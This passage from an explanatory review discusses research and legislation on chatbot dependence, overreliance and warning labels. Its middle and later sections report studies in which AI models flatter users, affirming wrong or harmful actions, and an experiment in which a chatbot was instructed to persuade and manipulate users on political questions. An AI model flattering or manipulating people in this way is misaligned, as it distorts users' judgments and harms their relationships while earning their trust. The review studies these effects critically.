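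A more recent survey raises doubts about session length as a measure of dependence. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and were more likely to say that their use had increased a lot. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups.

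Milton and colleagues point out that this finding is a problem for laws that take effect only after three hours of continuous use. A daily total, like the one in SB 1119, does count short visits, but someone who asks 30 two-minute questions a day would still use only half of the allowance.

The survey could have missed a modest link between session length and dependence, because Milton and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if it was large (a standardized effect size above 0.7) and survived a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also estimated their own use, and only five of the dependent participants used chatbots for companionship, the use that most worries legislators. The researchers write that their findings don't justify immediate changes to the law.

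### Does less time mean less overreliance?

Neither study measured whether people accepted wrong answers, so neither can show that less time leads to less overreliance. Fang and colleagues did find that people who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the trial were also more emotionally dependent on it. That hints at a connection to overreliance, since someone who trusts a chatbot may check it less, although trust is not the same as reliance.

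The young adults' accounts better illustrate how dependence and overreliance might overlap. Some described handing over schoolwork, decisions and difficult conversations. One who used a chatbot to complete assignments said, "I barely even read through the questions". This student would probably miss a wrong answer, and a one-hour limit would do little to prevent that because copying an answer takes a few seconds.

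A limit could reduce the number of wrong answers a person accepts without changing the overreliance rate. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, gets two wrong answers and accepts them both. If a time limit cuts this to ten questions, the person might get only one wrong answer and accept it. The overreliance rate is still 100%, because the person accepts every wrong answer, and they get nine fewer right answers. Whether the person is better off depends on what they do instead, since asking a teacher might be an improvement but copying from another chatbot would not.

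A time limit could even make people less careful. Someone with five minutes left before the chatbot locks may not check an answer they would otherwise have checked. No study seems to have tested this.

The objection that chatbot laws copy failed social media measures is therefore partly right. A reminder after three hours closely resembles a prompt that TikTok users dismissed, and legislators had little reason to expect it to work better. The objection is weaker against SB 1119, because a child can't dismiss its limits alone. Experience with gambling and games suggests that such limits can constrain use, but their effect depends on how easily children can borrow an adult's device or switch to another company's chatbot.

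Supporters of SB 1119 can also reply that its time limits are meant to stop minors from becoming dependent on chatbots, not to prevent factual mistakes. The law leaves out many of the chatbots that adults rely on for facts. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes those used only for customer service, so even a minor asking Air Canada's chatbot about a fare would see no timer.

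## The case for changing the AI system instead of the user

Labels, instructions and prompts leave the AI system unchanged, so users have to deal with its faults. People who would rather change the system think this makes the wrong person responsible. Air Canada knew its own refund policy and could have made its chatbot quote it, while Moffatt, the customer, had only a reply that looked fine. On this view, a line like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" shifts responsibility for faults onto users who can't see them, even though the company can fix them.

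### Changing the rules or changing the players

The argument for changing systems instead of individuals predates today's chatbots. Its best-known recent version is *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023), by two behavioural scientists who had spent years on measures aimed at individuals. The paper compares society to a game in which individual measures help people play better under the existing rules and system measures change the rules. For example, a gruesome picture on a cigarette pack is an individual measure, while a tobacco tax is a system measure.

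They argue that measures aimed at individuals usually achieve little. They cite an analysis of 126 randomized trials by two large US "nudge units", teams that test small changes such as rewording a letter. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges in academic journals, mostly because journals publish the successes.

Their more serious complaint is that weak measures can displace strong ones. In one set of experiments, people became less supportive of a carbon tax when they learned that a green-energy nudge was possible, and support rose when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. In Japan, households randomly assigned to report their own energy saving were also less supportive of a carbon tax. Chater and Loewenstein add that companies opposed to regulation have long promoted individual solutions for this reason.

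Other behavioural scientists replied that governments can use both individual measures and system changes. Zhao and Chen argue that individual measures can increase support for reform, and that reforms can fail without them. Harris, Jecks and Bendtsen (2023) say the effect of system changes can level off, and give alcohol and meat as examples. Thaler (2023), in *Nudging is being framed*, objects that changing a system takes laws, and therefore politics. Chater and Loewenstein reply in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023) that politics is the problem. Governments knew early on which measures would reduce smoking, but tobacco companies fought those measures.

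The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Chater and Loewenstein accept that pack warnings and tobacco taxes can coexist. Their evidence of displacement also comes largely from energy and the environment, and a meta-analysis they cite found only a small negative effect on support for policies. This evidence doesn't show that a warning beneath a chat box reduces support for improving chatbots. California required break reminders for minors in one chatbot law and later passed much stricter time limits, so the reminders evidently didn't block the limits there.

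Kristal and Davidai (2023) make a distinction more useful for AI, between individual measures that change behaviour directly and those that try to educate people. They consider only the educational ones ineffective. Small print about mistakes is educational, but a checkout that stops a customer and shows the fare rules is at most partly so.

### Flattery that users can't see

Sycophancy is a good test of the argument because the company can change it and the user may not notice it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

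The 49% figure seems to be a gap in percentage points. According to Stanford University (2026), it covers general requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The Decoder reported that people affirmed the asker 39% of the time on the advice questions, and that the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The average model affirmed the asker about 87% of the time, whereas "49% more often" would normally mean 58%. These rates count only answers that clearly took a side, which the median model gave to fewer than a third of the advice questions.

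Cheng and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one case, the writer had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. In a popular reply quoted by Fortune (2026), another user wrote, "The lack of trash bins is not an oversight," explaining that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, which included faking a supervisor's signature. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the rates may not hold for current models.

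Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see what flattery does to users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that either endorsed or criticised their actions. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute, read a flattering or critical AI reply, and then wrote to the other person. Half of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who read a critical one.

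However, the comparison was with critical replies rather than neutral ones. In the live experiment, the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore exist because criticism made people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. The live experiment also measured what people intended to do about the conflict, not what they did.

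### Why companies may not fix it

In the live experiment, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also trusted it more, and often called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only agreeing with them.

Companies usually fix faults because customers complain or leave, but this preference for flattering answers weakens that pressure. A traveller who loses money on a ticket knows something went wrong, but someone who leaves a chat feeling vindicated has nothing to complain about, and the friend who never gets an apology isn't the company's customer. Companies also train models to satisfy users, so if flattering answers get higher ratings, training can make the next model more flattering. A company that made its chatbot blunter could lose users to a competitor.

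Companies have some incentive to make their AI systems less flattering. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after a public backlash against its flattery. But that flattery was blatant enough for users to notice, and most of the participants' comments about objectivity suggest that people mistake milder flattery for good advice.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study with the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, they randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. They asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

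The sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. Both effects were small (about 0.2 in standardized terms), and people didn't spend less time with others. The researchers chose topics on which flattery was likely to do harm, so the effects in ordinary use may be smaller.

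In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This strengthens the suspicion that criticism produced part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although those experiments measured different outcomes.

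Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbot styles, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. The researchers conclude that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that prevention will depend mainly on changing the models. The experiment supports the first conclusion well, but the second goes beyond what it tested, because nobody told participants which chatbot was flattering them.

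The study shows that the change is technically possible. All three chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o, and the researchers made the neutral one by adding a second step that removed validating language from its replies. Users found it less helpful, so the commercial problem remains.

### New York bans flattery for minors

The law can require changes that companies have little reason to make themselves. On October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits 12 "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, starting January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has feelings, encourage secrecy, or "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It also bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor told it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

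The law holds the company responsible, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and voids any contract term that would shift liability to users. It covers general chatbots as well as companion apps, but exempts chatbots used only for customer service.

The text never defines flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). If a chatbot told a 15-year-old that their essay had a strong opening, an enforcer would have to judge the essay to know whether the comment was useful feedback or flattery.

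A cautious company might respond by removing all praise or barring minors. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill, warns that poorer students who use AI instead of a private tutor would lose the most if companies withdrew their tools. The risk is real, even though the council represents businesses that would have to comply.

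Cheng and colleagues propose an audit before release, which would be easier to define. An auditor could ask a model thousands of questions and compare how often it affirms the user with how often people do, without having to decide whether a particular compliment was deserved. New York's attorney general can issue regulations under the new law and could perhaps use such a measure to make the ban workable.

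### What a better model leaves unfixed

Improving the system protects people who would never read a warning, without causing them to miss any correct answers. But some errors will remain, and users who see fewer mistakes may stop looking for them. The invented figures below show how much this drop in checking could matter.

| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of them accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
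| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Much better model, equally careful user | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Much better model, more trusting user | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Slightly better model, more trusting user | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

With the much better model, the trusting user accepts fewer wrong answers than before, even though the overreliance rate has risen from 50% to 90%. With the slightly better model, the user accepts more wrong answers than before because the extra trust outweighs the improvement. So neither the overreliance rate nor the error rate alone shows whether a change to the model worked.

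Retraining the model also can't fix every fault. A chatbot that advises on a quarrel usually hears only one side. A less sycophantic model might ask how the other person saw things, but it would still depend on the user's account, so a prompt reminding the user of what the chatbot hasn't heard could help.

Changing the system can also change what the user has to do. A tutoring chatbot that gives hints instead of answers, for example, works by making the student do more.

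### Comparing a changed model with a labelled one

Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour, but neither team tested a warning about flattery. Their results show that a model's behaviour matters, not that changing it works better than telling users about it. To compare the two approaches, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups:

| | No label | Label warning of flattery |
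| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual model | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Less sycophantic model | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of the label, and comparing groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of the new model. If group 4 did better than group 3, the label would be worth keeping even after the company improved the model. Otherwise, it would be redundant, at least for this fault.

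The trial would need some conflicts in which the user was in the right. Otherwise a chatbot that told everyone to apologise would look like a success. Researchers should also let participants switch to a more flattering chatbot partway through, because a better model can't help people who have stopped using it. A few weeks later, the researchers could ask participants whether they had contacted the other party and what had happened.

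## Do warnings change what people do with AI advice, or only what they think of it?

Researchers have tested whether a label warning of flattery helps people who use a flattering chatbot. Their result is the main evidence for the pessimistic view that warning labels lower people's opinion of an AI system but leave them just as likely to follow its advice. If that view is right, a label could do harm by leading users and legislators to think it protects people when it doesn't.

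### Three banners about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people recruited online each discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either no label or one of three banners. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second said that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

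The table shows how much each banner changed people's answers compared with no label. The figures are standardized effect sizes (d), the difference between two groups divided by the spread of the measure. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | May agree when you are wrong | Same, plus the harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
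| Moral trust in the chatbot | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two banners that mentioned flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it slightly less objective. No banner significantly changed whether people thought they were in the right or whether they meant to apologise or make amends.

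The plain "AI, not human" banner had no detectable effect on anything. New York's companion law requires much the same message every three hours. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in their work on flattery. According to The Decoder, they told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and knowing it was from an AI did not protect people from its influence. Such a notice may still help anyone who believes a chatbot is human, but there is little reason to expect it to make people more careful with advice.

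### How much the banner experiment rules out

The researchers conclude that labels change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them. Their figures support a weaker claim. Before the experiment, they decided to count a label as having no meaningful effect on influence only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. Only two of the six intervals for influence clearly meet this rule, both for the intention to make amends. A third ends at exactly 0.15, and the other three, all for the banners that mentioned flattery, extend to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20. The experiment is therefore inconclusive by the researchers' own rule for most of the comparisons that matter.

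The gap between the labels' effects on opinions and on judgments is also less certain than it looks. The strongest banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. Showing a gap would require testing the difference between them, and the researchers tested each one only against zero. The intention to make amends is better evidence of a gap, since the strongest banner had almost no effect on it.

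Still, the experiment makes a large benefit unlikely. If ratings on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the largest effect within any of the intervals, 0.20 standard deviations, would be 0.3 points. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people with a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than people with a critical one. A banner might undo a modest part of that difference, but probably not most of it.

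Every group talked to the flattering chatbot and none to a neutral one, so the experiment cannot show how much the flattery influenced people or what share of that influence a banner removed. It also cannot show whether the same banner would put people off a chatbot that gave fair advice, the equivalent of underreliance.

The outcomes, including the lower likelihood of using the chatbot again, are also only stated intentions. Agreeing with the statement "I should apologize for what happened" is much easier than phoning an estranged friend. If people did use the chatbot less, the label would help with dependence, even if it didn't improve their decisions.

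Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) found a wider gap in an experiment that tested six interventions on 3,982 people. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.23, while the effect on attitude change was −0.04 (both figures are g, which is nearly the same as d). Even with the whole sample split into two equal groups, an effect of 0.04 could easily be chance, while one of 0.23 could not. This is better evidence than the banner experiment that interventions can change people's opinions of a chatbot much more than they change its influence on their attitudes.

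### Warnings about mistakes

Warnings about flattery are rare outside the laboratory. ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes is more familiar, and *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested its exact wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, chose between two possible diagnoses for each, and then saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that explained why the other diagnosis was correct. One of the two groups saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

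The paper's title overstates its result. These students mostly ignored ChatGPT with or without a warning, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. Their average "weight of advice", which runs from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely, was 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that once an adviser's credibility is low enough, further cautions make little difference. They may be right, but an experiment on students who relied on ChatGPT so little can't show how the warning affects people who trust it too much.

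The odds ratio of 1.09 also has a very wide confidence interval, from 0.46 to 2.59. That is consistent with a warning cutting the share of changed diagnoses from 15.3% to about 8%, or raising it to about 32%. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, changing one's mind wasn't necessarily a mistake, so the experiment measured how much advice students took rather than whether they relied on it too much.

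One result suggests the warning may have affected students' behaviour. Among those who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059). If this difference isn't due to chance, the warning encouraged some students to argue with advice they had already decided to reject.

Stronger wording doesn't clearly help. In *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, more than 900 people considered a legal problem, said what they would do, and then asked a chatbot for advice. Some had first seen a weak, medium or strong warning, modelled on those in real chatbots. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust or reliance, and the modest effects of the stronger ones were inconclusive. Each of the five groups had fewer than about 200 people, which is small for detecting an effect of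 the size labels seem to have.

General calls for skepticism can backfire. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI system whose advice got worse during the experiment. Urging people to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, the research centre where they work.

### Two disclaimers that may have helped

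Disclaimers have done better in at least two experiments, both led by Jessica Bo at the University of Toronto. In one, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), university students used a tutor based on GPT-4 for a class assignment, and some of them received replies that included a disclaimer about the tutor's reliability. The researchers concluded that these messages may reduce overreliance when the tutor's advice is wrong. The experiment used an earlier generation of chatbot, but the students were doing real coursework, unlike participants in most later experiments. The disclaimer was also hard to miss because it was part of the reply.

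The other experiment measured the drawbacks of a warning as well as its benefits. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. People first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again, with a bonus for being right. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, while others saw it with one of two more elaborate changes.

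The three measures generally reduced overreliance, but they also reduced useful reliance. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. One possible reason is that people who doubt an argument can reread the question and check the reasoning, while people who doubt an estimate of the number of beans can't count the hidden ones. If so, a warning to be careful would help only people who have some way to check. This is a guess, because the two tasks differed in many other ways and each person answered only two questions of each kind.

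### Short lessons about AI

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested something longer than a one-line warning, a few minutes of teaching, with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One group read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real errors. The other read only a general introduction. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

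| | General introduction | Text on AI's limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong solutions accepted (overreliance) | 56% | 49% |
| Right solutions rejected (underreliance) | 19% | 37% |

The drop in overreliance could be due to chance, but the rise in underreliance was statistically significant. The longer text seems to have caused more wrong choices than it prevented. Students who read it made the wrong choice in about 3.4 of eight puzzles on average, compared with 3.0 for the others.

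Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply made students averse to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But 36 students are too few to rule this out. By a rough calculation from their averages, the true change in overreliance could be anywhere from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. A general aversion that made students reject 15% more of ChatGPT's advice, good or bad, would fit both rows of the table.

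In two earlier trials, from 2021 and 2023, a short text did reduce overreliance, but those trials used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Longer teaching may also be more effective than a short text. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved pupils' scores on a science task and made their judgments of AI answers more accurate. A workshop of that length is practical in a school but not in a chat interface.

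### Intentions to check and intentions to ask

Two other trials have encouraging results, but these cover only what people intended to do. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about travel and poor sleep. Half of them saw answers with source labels and a short message, which warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them and advised them to check authoritative sources or consult a professional.

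With these additions, people rated their intention to check the answer at 4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41 without them. Their intention to rely on the answer hardly differed (4.97 with the additions and 5.03 without), which makes sense if they expected the check to confirm the answer. But they had just read a message advising them to check, and some may only have been repeating that advice.

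Yu and colleagues included one small test of behaviour. After the questions, participants could open a panel with information about sources, and 42% of those who had seen the additions did so, compared with 27% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.76, with an interval from 0.95 to 3.27, so the difference could be chance. Opening the panel also hardly counts as verification, because the labels had generic names such as "authoritative source A" and the panel contained only brief, neutral text.

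In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues looked at an earlier decision, whether to ask a chatbot at all. Their 592 participants were Australians without a university education who had used ChatGPT. Some watched a short animation about asking it health questions, others saw the same kind of material as still images, and a control group saw neither. On a five-point scale, the intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. The material made no difference to the intention to ask lower-risk questions.

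A good warning needs this selective effect, but most of the other experiments didn't find it. The lesson was probably selective because people can recognise a risky question before they ask it, but usually can't recognise a wrong answer. The trial doesn't show what people would do instead of asking, and someone who decides not to ask ChatGPT about chest pain is better off only if they then call a doctor.

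### A warning that reduced political persuasion

The best evidence that a warning can reduce an AI system's influence comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The researchers instructed the chatbot to change each participant's mind, and it argued against their initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale.

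Before the conversation, some participants read a warning, just under 60 words long, that a chatbot "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can instruct it to persuade or manipulate, and that it may emphasise one side of an issue. This went well beyond a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

Without a warning, people's views moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the chatbot argued. Warnings cut this movement by an average of 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The average reduction in points was about 2.1 (0.7 to 3.4), which is only a quarter of 8.4. The two figures differ because the chatbot was much more persuasive on some topics than on others, so averaging the percentages gives a different result from averaging the points. Both intervals exclude zero, while all the intervals for influence in the banner experiment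 included it.

People's trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. This is almost the reverse of the banner experiment, where trust fell and influence didn't clearly change. The experiments measured trust differently, though. Orchinik and Rand asked about AI in general, while people who saw the banners rated the chatbot they had just used.

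The evidence has some of the same weaknesses as the banner experiment. Orchinik and Rand measured views immediately after the conversation, and a person who has just read about manipulation may not want to admit to having been swayed. One of the five measures in the first experiment was closer to real behaviour, a choice of which charity should receive $100, but they didn't report it separately. They also never paired the warning with an honest, balanced chatbot. People might have resisted that chatbot just as much, which would mean the warning caused underreliance. Orchinik and Rand call for tests on useful persuasion and on factual beliefs.

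### Explanations for the gap

The flattery banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot, so their weak effect can't be simply because people overlooked them. The drop in trust also seems to rule out the explanation that warnings generally make a chatbot look more honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that some people did read disclaimers as a sign of honesty, but the study had only 52 participants, far fewer than the banner experiment, and its measure was questionable. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.26 from those who saw one in a banner.

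The paper on the banner experiment suggests that warnings may give people a false sense that they understand the chatbot, which makes them rely on it more. It cites Puppart and Aru's trial in support, but the trial is evidence against this. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limits did report understanding it better, but they then accepted fewer of its solutions, both right and wrong.

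Another possible explanation is that people think flattery sways others but not them. If so, a more specific warning should help. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand gave some people the general warning and also told them exactly which view the chatbot would try to persuade them of. The two together reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because both estimates were imprecise and political arguments may be unlike flattery.

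Users may also discount a chatbot's flattery already, so a label gives them nothing new. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided without AI. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the opposite.

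Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people learn how much ordinary chatbots flatter and allow for it. Consistent with this, the choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of other people. But when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people's choices converged less, so they evidently didn't allow for all of the extra flattery. The chatbot in the banner experiment was instructed to take the user's side every time, so the label should have been informative to users accustomed to milder flattery.

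The label may not have told people what they needed to know, which is how much the chatbot flatters. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly and knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic. If the chatbot is extremely sycophantic, the user soon notices and becomes skeptical. If it is less so, the user can still grow confident in a false belief, and does so more often than with a chatbot whose errors are unrelated to what the user thinks. Knowing about flattery is therefore not always enough to protect even an ideal reasoner, though a simulation can't show that real people fail for the same reason.

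Flattery may instead work through feelings that a label doesn't change. None of the banners reduced people's sense that the chatbot understood, validated and cared about them. By contrast, pictures on cigarette packs changed feelings and behaviour but not beliefs about risk. This explanation fits the banner results well, but no experiment has changed these feelings alone to see whether the chatbot's influence falls with them.

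The political warning may have worked better than the flattery banners for a simpler reason. The political chatbot usually argued against what people already thought, so those who took the warning seriously only had to keep their opinion. The flattering chatbot agreed with people, so taking its banner seriously meant considering that they had treated a friend or relative badly. People are probably more willing to keep an opinion than to blame themselves. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot argue for a view the person already holds, with and without the political warning.

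For ordinary factual mistakes, the problem may be that a general warning can't help people recognise a particular wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants learned the correct answer after each piece of AI advice. These participants adjusted how much they relied on the AI according to how often it was right. In trials without this feedback, the AI changed people's answers 89% of the time when they had been unsure and 44% of the time when they had been confident. Even with feedback, reliance on a consistently unhelpful AI fell to about the level of chance only among people who had initially been very confident in their own answers.

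## Can a cue reduce reliance on wrong answers but not on right ones?

A warning can reduce overreliance and still leave people worse off. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its users accept 76 of the right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. They reject the other ten answers, work out those questions themselves and get half of them right, which brings their total to 81 correct. After the company adds a general warning, users accept only 60 of the right answers and ten of the wrong ones. If they still get half of the rejected questions right, their total falls to 75.

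| | No warning | General warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 10 |
| Questions users work out themselves | 10 | 30 |
| Of these, answered correctly | 5 | 15 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 25% |
| Final score | 81 | 75 |

The warning lowers users' score by six points to 75, which is below the 80 they would get by accepting every AI answer. Someone who measured only overreliance would still call it a success. It would also pass another common test, described by Ibrahim and colleagues, of whether people do better with AI than alone. If users scored 50 without the AI, 75 would look like a large improvement.

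### When doubting an answer helps

The warning changed what users did with 20 answers, 16 right and four wrong. Users earned ten points by working out the answers, six fewer than the 16 they would have earned by accepting all 20.

The same calculation works for any cue. Suppose a cue makes users reject *n* more answers. If the AI is right on a share *p* of those answers, and users working alone are right on a share *q* of the same questions, the score changes by *n* × (*q* − *p*). Here the change is 20 × (0.5 − 0.8), or −6. Rejecting an answer helps only when the user is more likely than the AI to get that question right.

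The AI's overall accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the answers that people newly reject. The general warning led users to reject answers that were right 80% of the time, the same as the AI's average, so they did no better than if they had chosen which answers to reject at random. Suppose a different cue made users reject eight more wrong answers and only two more right ones. The AI would be right on 20% of those ten and users on half, so the score would rise from 81 to 84. Overreliance would fall to 30%, and underreliance would rise only to 7.5%.

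Even a general warning can help people who have a good way to check answers. If users looked up every answer they rejected and got 90% of those questions right, they would score 87 with the warning and 85 without it, although they would have to look up 30 answers instead of ten.

The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they often aren't. If a wrong drug dose could kill someone and calling a pharmacist takes five minutes, it makes sense to call even when the answer is probably right.

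### Three changes to the same advice

Bo and colleagues, who tested a disclaimer on logic questions and jars of beans, also tested two other changes to GPT-4o's advice. One highlighted words in red or pink if the model had assigned them a low probability. The other gave the reasoning but left out the final answer, so participants had to work out what the advice implied. The table shows the results for the law school logic questions, counting only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

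| Form of advice | Bad advice followed | Good advice ignored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both significantly reduced overreliance. They also seem to have made people ignore more good advice, though neither increase was statistically significant. With the disclaimer, people followed less bad advice and ignored less good advice, which is surprising because the message was the same on every answer. The evidence for this is weak, because the combined measure of appropriate reliance only just reached significance (p = 0.04) and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

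None of the three changes significantly improved people's final answers. The advice was designed to be right half the time, while participants alone got only 36% of the logic questions right. Judging by Bo and colleagues' figures, cases where only the AI was right were about twice as common as cases where only the participant was. Doubting the advice more was therefore unlikely to raise scores unless people doubted the advice that was wrong. The researchers also counted people as overrelying if they swapped one wrong answer for another, which doesn't change their score.

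The estimates of beans and sweets in jars show the same trade-off more clearly. When the advice did not include a final number, the share of people who moved at all toward bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved toward good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Highlighting made people less likely to adopt good advice in full (30%, compared with 47% for unchanged advice).

### "I'm not sure, but…"

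A chatbot's answers can also include expressions of doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions, and everyone could search the web. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A second group saw impersonal wording instead, such as "It's not clear, but". A third saw no expressions of doubt, and a fourth had no AI.

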